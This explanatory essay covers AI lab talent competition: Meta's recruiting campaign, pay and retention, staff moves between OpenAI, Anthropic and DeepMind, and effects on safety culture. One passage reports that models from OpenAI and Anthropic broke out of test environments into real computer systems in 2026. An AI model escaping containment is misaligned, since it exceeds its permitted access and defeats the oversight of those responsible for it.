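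The available figures for 2026 suggest that pay at these firms is high but nine-figure packages are still exceptional. 新智元 reports that the median for a junior software engineer at Anthropic is $250,000 in salary plus $125,000 in equity, and that senior software engineers there receive about $562,000 in total. 钟 gives a range of $500,000 to $2 million a year for senior researchers at Google DeepMind, and a starting base salary of $650,000 in Meta's offers. Both articles date from August and rely on other reports. The firms can't be ranked from these figures because some cover only salary or shares and others cover total pay.

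### Who stayed

Some recruits soon left. In August 2025 Meta confirmed that Ethan Knight had quit TBD Lab within weeks, and that Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal had left the wider division, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Shengjia Zhao reportedly threatened to return to OpenAI before Meta made him chief scientist. Gizmodo reported that Business Insider had counted at least eight departures from the division in its first two months, including some people who had worked at Meta for years. Meta's spokesman said that after intense recruiting, it was normal for some people to decide to stay in their old jobs.

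Three of the most prominent recruits have since left. Pang went to OpenAI in early 2026 after about seven months at Meta, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. Jiahui Yu, one of the eleven in Zuckerberg's memo, announced in August 2026, after fourteen months, that he was leaving to start a company (智东西, *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事*, 2026). Tulloch's departure became public in September, less than a year after he arrived. He had waited until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026).

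These cases don't give a retention rate. Meta doesn't appear to have published one, and the press is more likely to report when a famous recruit leaves than when one stays. Wang was still in charge in late August 2026, more than a year after joining. At least one of the eleven had left by then.

Meta has kept recruiting. Five members of Thinking Machines Lab's founding group had joined it by April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). In August 2026 it hired Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI earlier that year (Fried, 2026).

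A group of safety specialists stayed for a much shorter time. In late June 2026 Meta hired staff from the startup Virtue AI, including its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported on October 2 that the arrangement had ended. Stone blamed a clash of working styles and said MSL was still working on safety, according to *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026).

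### Whether the campaign worked

The best evidence in Meta's favour is what the new team released. MSL's first reasoning model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026, less than a year after the memo, and image and video models followed. Yu's team worked on all three, and Tulloch stayed until the September launch, so Meta got finished products from both men before they left. Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for the Muse assistant in its first month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Meta's huge existing audience surely helped attract them.

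The cost was also modest by Meta's standards. Even if all 50 recruits had received the largest package Wired reported, which they certainly didn't, the total would have been $3.75 billion a year, or between 5% and 6% of the $64 billion to $72 billion Meta planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. A small improvement in how well Meta used its chips could justify that. People who left early also gave up unvested shares, so Meta never paid their full packages. The Scale investment is harder to defend on these grounds because it equalled about a fifth of that year's infrastructure budget.

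But Zuckerberg had aimed higher, writing in the memo that he wanted to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". More than sixteen months later, Meta was still well behind on the available independent scores. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder, which Meta released in October, 44 on an index that combines several tests. The top score was 65, for Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, which had refused to join the bidding. Meta's best model may be closer, because Artificial Analysis did not score the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Meta also reported state-of-the-art results on agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job over many steps.

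The campaign seems to have got Meta back to building competitive products without putting it in the lead. It's unclear how much of that came from the pay, because Meta changed its leadership, organisation and spending on chips at the same time as its staff, and nobody knows what its old team would have built with the new chips. Anthropic's lead doesn't show that high offers are useless, since Anthropic already had a better model than Meta before the campaign began. A fairer test would compare many similar teams that differed mainly in pay, but the labs keep those figures private.

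## Staff moves between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and safety culture

Anthropic stayed out of the bidding for researchers in 2025 but still gained some from its competitors, perhaps partly because of its reputation for caution. If researchers choose employers for that reason, competition for them could change a lab's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how seriously it treats risks when reducing them conflicts with speed or profit.

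### The people who left OpenAI over safety

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research when he resigned in December 2020. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with six others who had worked there, including his sister Daniela. In 2023 he told Fortune that the group had believed models would keep improving with more computing power, and that developers needed "something in addition to just scaling the models up, which is alignment or safety". Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. When announcing Amodei's departure, OpenAI wished the group well and predicted that their project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Amodei has also said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, so he probably left both because of safety and because he wanted to be in charge.

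In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received its promised share.

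OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Altman replied to Leike that "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it". In a longer statement, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it was fine if safety requirements delayed releases.

Leike joined Anthropic two weeks later. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had taken over the alignment work, followed in August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but that OpenAI's leaders had supported it. He left Anthropic after about six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI in April because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, told Fortune he estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working there on the risks of very advanced AI had left.

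### How criticising OpenAI could cost a leaver their shares

Until May 2024, outsiders could learn little from a former OpenAI employee's silence about the company. Vox's Kelsey Piper reported that month that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who didn't sign within 60 days could lose their vested shares. The documents also let OpenAI exclude people from the share sales it arranged, which were the only way for staff to sell because the company was private. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

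Altman apologised the day after the first article. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that carried his signature and allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

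Anthropic had used milder non-disparagement terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some severance agreements had included them. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested shares and was removing them.

### What the counts show

The best-known figures on these moves come from a report that the venture capital firm SignalFire published on May 20, 2025. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor (SignalFire, 2025). The figures sometimes appear with a June date because Fortune (2025) covered the report on June 3.

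SignalFire took its data from public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves and may leave out of date. Its text gives the ratios but not the number of engineers who moved. It also doesn't explain whether "likelier" accounts for the labs' different sizes, which could matter a lot. In a hypothetical example, if OpenAI had 2,000 engineers and Anthropic had 500, and 40 moved to Anthropic while 5 went the other way, the flow would be 8 to 1. But 2% of OpenAI's engineers would have left for Anthropic and 1% of Anthropic's for OpenAI, so an individual engineer at OpenAI would have been only twice as likely to switch.

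The report also found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, against 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was small. With so few hires, the two-point lead over DeepMind means little, but the 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to dismiss.

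SignalFire's next annual report (2026) has no new lab-to-lab ratio. The most recent count is from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported Zeki's results in August. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

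Both firms have also compared how many people each company hires for every one it loses. The SignalFire figures below come from a later study, which OODA Loop summarised in *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*.

| Hires per departure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignalFire, engineers | 2.68 | 2.18 | 2.07 | 1.17 |
| Zeki Data, research and advanced engineering staff | 22 | 5.7 | 3 | about 2 (DeepMind only) |

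The order is the same in both sets of numbers, but the sizes differ so much that neither set deserves much weight alone. The two firms counted different jobs over different periods. A fast-growing company also scores well on this measure even if many people leave.

Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction for the labs' different growth rates. By those figures, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by about 97%. If Anthropic started a year with 100 people, added a net 152 and hired 22 for each one who left, it would have lost about 7. The same calculation with OpenAI's figures gives about 21. This combines growth rates averaged over several years with hiring ratios for 2025, so it could be well off, but it suggests that faster growth doesn't fully explain Anthropic's lead.

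None of these datasets records why anyone moved. SignalFire credits Anthropic's success to researchers' autonomy, flexible work and Claude's popularity with developers, and doesn't mention safety. The three current and two former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan blamed departures on rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. The data support the claim that staff are moving towards Anthropic, but the evidence that they do so for safety comes from what a few individuals have said.

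### The moves of 2026

The most prominent recruits of 2026 mostly gave reasons other than safety for moving, or none. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left in 2024, announced on May 19 that he was joining Anthropic's pre-training team, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). That team does the large training runs that give Claude its basic knowledge and abilities. His new group will use Claude to speed up that work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic to supercharge Claude's pre-training with AI*.

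A month later John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic after almost nine years, just after Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. He gave no reason for leaving (听雨, 2026, *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将*). Two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. According to Zeki, 13 of the 29 people who wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper have now left DeepMind.

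Lilian Weng was OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety until November 2024, and then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2026 she said she was leaving Thinking Machines because being a co-founder had affected her health and she wanted a narrower job. Days later The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Her new job could involve safety, but recursive self-improvement is also the field that most worries many safety researchers.

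### Whether a lab becomes less safe when its safety staff leave

OpenAI lost expertise in 2024. Leike and Sutskever had led its work on controlling very capable systems, and Schulman left three months after taking over from Leike. People who stay may also find it harder to object to a risky release once their most senior allies have left.

But Leike complained that OpenAI had already stopped giving safety enough priority. If he was right, a weak safety culture at least partly caused the departures, and keeping him without giving him the computing power he wanted might have changed little. OpenAI could also hire replacements. In February 2026, it recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead its preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause severe harm.

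The number of staff who leave a lab doesn't measure how it behaves, and the available evidence of behaviour doesn't clearly distinguish the labs. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. If losing safety staff were the main cause of such failures, Anthropic should have avoided them.

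### Whether it helps to gather cautious people in one lab

Anthropic has made some choices that fit its reputation for safety. It limited access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and it lost government contracts after refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology. But Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, notes that these choices may not have reduced its overall revenue. Its Claude app rose to first in the US app store after the dispute with the military. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls Anthropic's safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)".

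The people who make a lab careful also help it succeed. A lab's good reputation attracts researchers like Karpathy and Jumper, who improve its models, and better models put pressure on competitors to hurry. Anthropic's usual defence is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, cautious developers should be among the leaders. This argument is reasonable only if Anthropic's caution changes what other labs do, or if Anthropic would slow down when caution required it.

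Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan to keep building.

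In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" and of China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. This is one person's view after four months at Anthropic, although senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of it. It suggests that a lab whose staff take the risks seriously can still race, because each of them may think that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

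### Whether people carry safety methods with them

A more hopeful argument is that researchers take good safety methods to their next employer. Leike's career fits this argument. At DeepMind in 2017, he worked with Amodei and others at OpenAI on a method for training AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour, which later became a standard way to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. At OpenAI he studied how people can supervise models more capable than themselves, and he continued that work at Anthropic.

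Safety methods also spread without anyone changing jobs. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter precautions to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and DeepMind followed in May 2024. A lab has less reason to hide a safety method than a training technique, since it loses little if a competitor becomes safer.

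Staff moves between labs matter more when labs publish less. Nolan cites a 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers, making it harder to publish studies that exposed weaknesses in its products. Researchers who leave can still apply the general lessons of such work elsewhere, within the limits of trade-secret law. They can also apply what they know about making models more capable, and nobody has measured which kind of knowledge spreads more through these moves.

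### What staff can get by threatening to leave

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Greg Brockman unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had offered jobs to all OpenAI employees, who could start at once because California bans noncompetes. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

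The letter shows how much power researchers have when they act together, but they used it to defeat a non-profit board whose duty was to put OpenAI's mission before profit. The board's interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, said that it hadn't acted over a specific disagreement on safety, so the letter wasn't simply a vote against caution. Money probably mattered too, because the crisis had put at risk a planned sale of staff shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Business Insider later reported that many employees had never wanted to work for Microsoft, but their threat to move there worked because the board couldn't be sure they were bluffing.

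By 2026 some researchers were using the same leverage for regulation and safety. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported in October that Brockman had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that OpenAI researchers had criticised. Staff told her they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including a California auditing bill. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

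It's hard to know how much of this the staff caused. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's policy changes to the rapid progress of its technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to political hostility and had decided to shape regulation they could no longer prevent. Brockman did cancel his donation, but the evidence that staff played a part comes mostly from the staff themselves.

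Researchers' leverage also has limits. OpenAI fired three employees on October 1, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. Curi read this as a sign that the company would tolerate only so much dissent, while OpenAI described the matter as a breach of trust. The researchers with leverage are mainly those who are hard to replace, and some of them told Axios they expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work.

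The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the possibility of leaving makes a complaint more powerful, but if leaving is easy, the people who care most go first and the complaints stop. OpenAI's safety researchers had some influence while they could threaten to resign. Those who moved to Anthropic lost that influence over OpenAI and could only threaten to leave their new employer.

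### Whether money changes motives

Amodei has expressed concern that new recruits are coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission, according to an Axios report citing one unnamed source. He doesn't appear to have said so publicly, but Anthropic's interviews are consistent with the report. One candidate told Mills that an interviewer had asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Two former employees said the question was new, although online posts suggest that candidates were already hearing it in 2025. The question probably filters out few people, since candidates pay for interview coaching and can guess the preferred answer.

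The sums became much larger on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares at $83 each. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. A few hundred very large holdings pull up that average. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, quotes an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million, so the median is probably nearer $10 million.

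Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. For someone with the average holding, those portions are worth $4.4 million and $15.4 million at the offer price. Sales of the rest depend on vesting and lock-up rules, which bar sales for a time after a listing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires* (2026).

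This wealth could strengthen or weaken safety culture. An employee with several million dollars in the bank can afford to object to a decision or resign over it, which was much harder for OpenAI staff who risked losing nearly everything they owned. But most of that employee's fortune is still in Anthropic shares, which is a reason to oppose a delay that would lower their price. Coxon avoided that conflict at Anthropic by leaving two months before any of his shares there vested. He still owns OpenAI shares, though his warning was just as critical of OpenAI.

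The evidence is better on whether people leave after a listing. International Business Times cites a 2017 Federal Reserve study by Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, which used US census data matching workers to employers. It found that going public causes more employees to leave for startups, but not for established firms, apparently because their new wealth makes the risk easier to bear. If Anthropic follows that pattern, it will lose people mainly to new companies, not to OpenAI or Google. Its shares have traded for barely two weeks, and the larger opportunity to sell comes only after the 2026 results.
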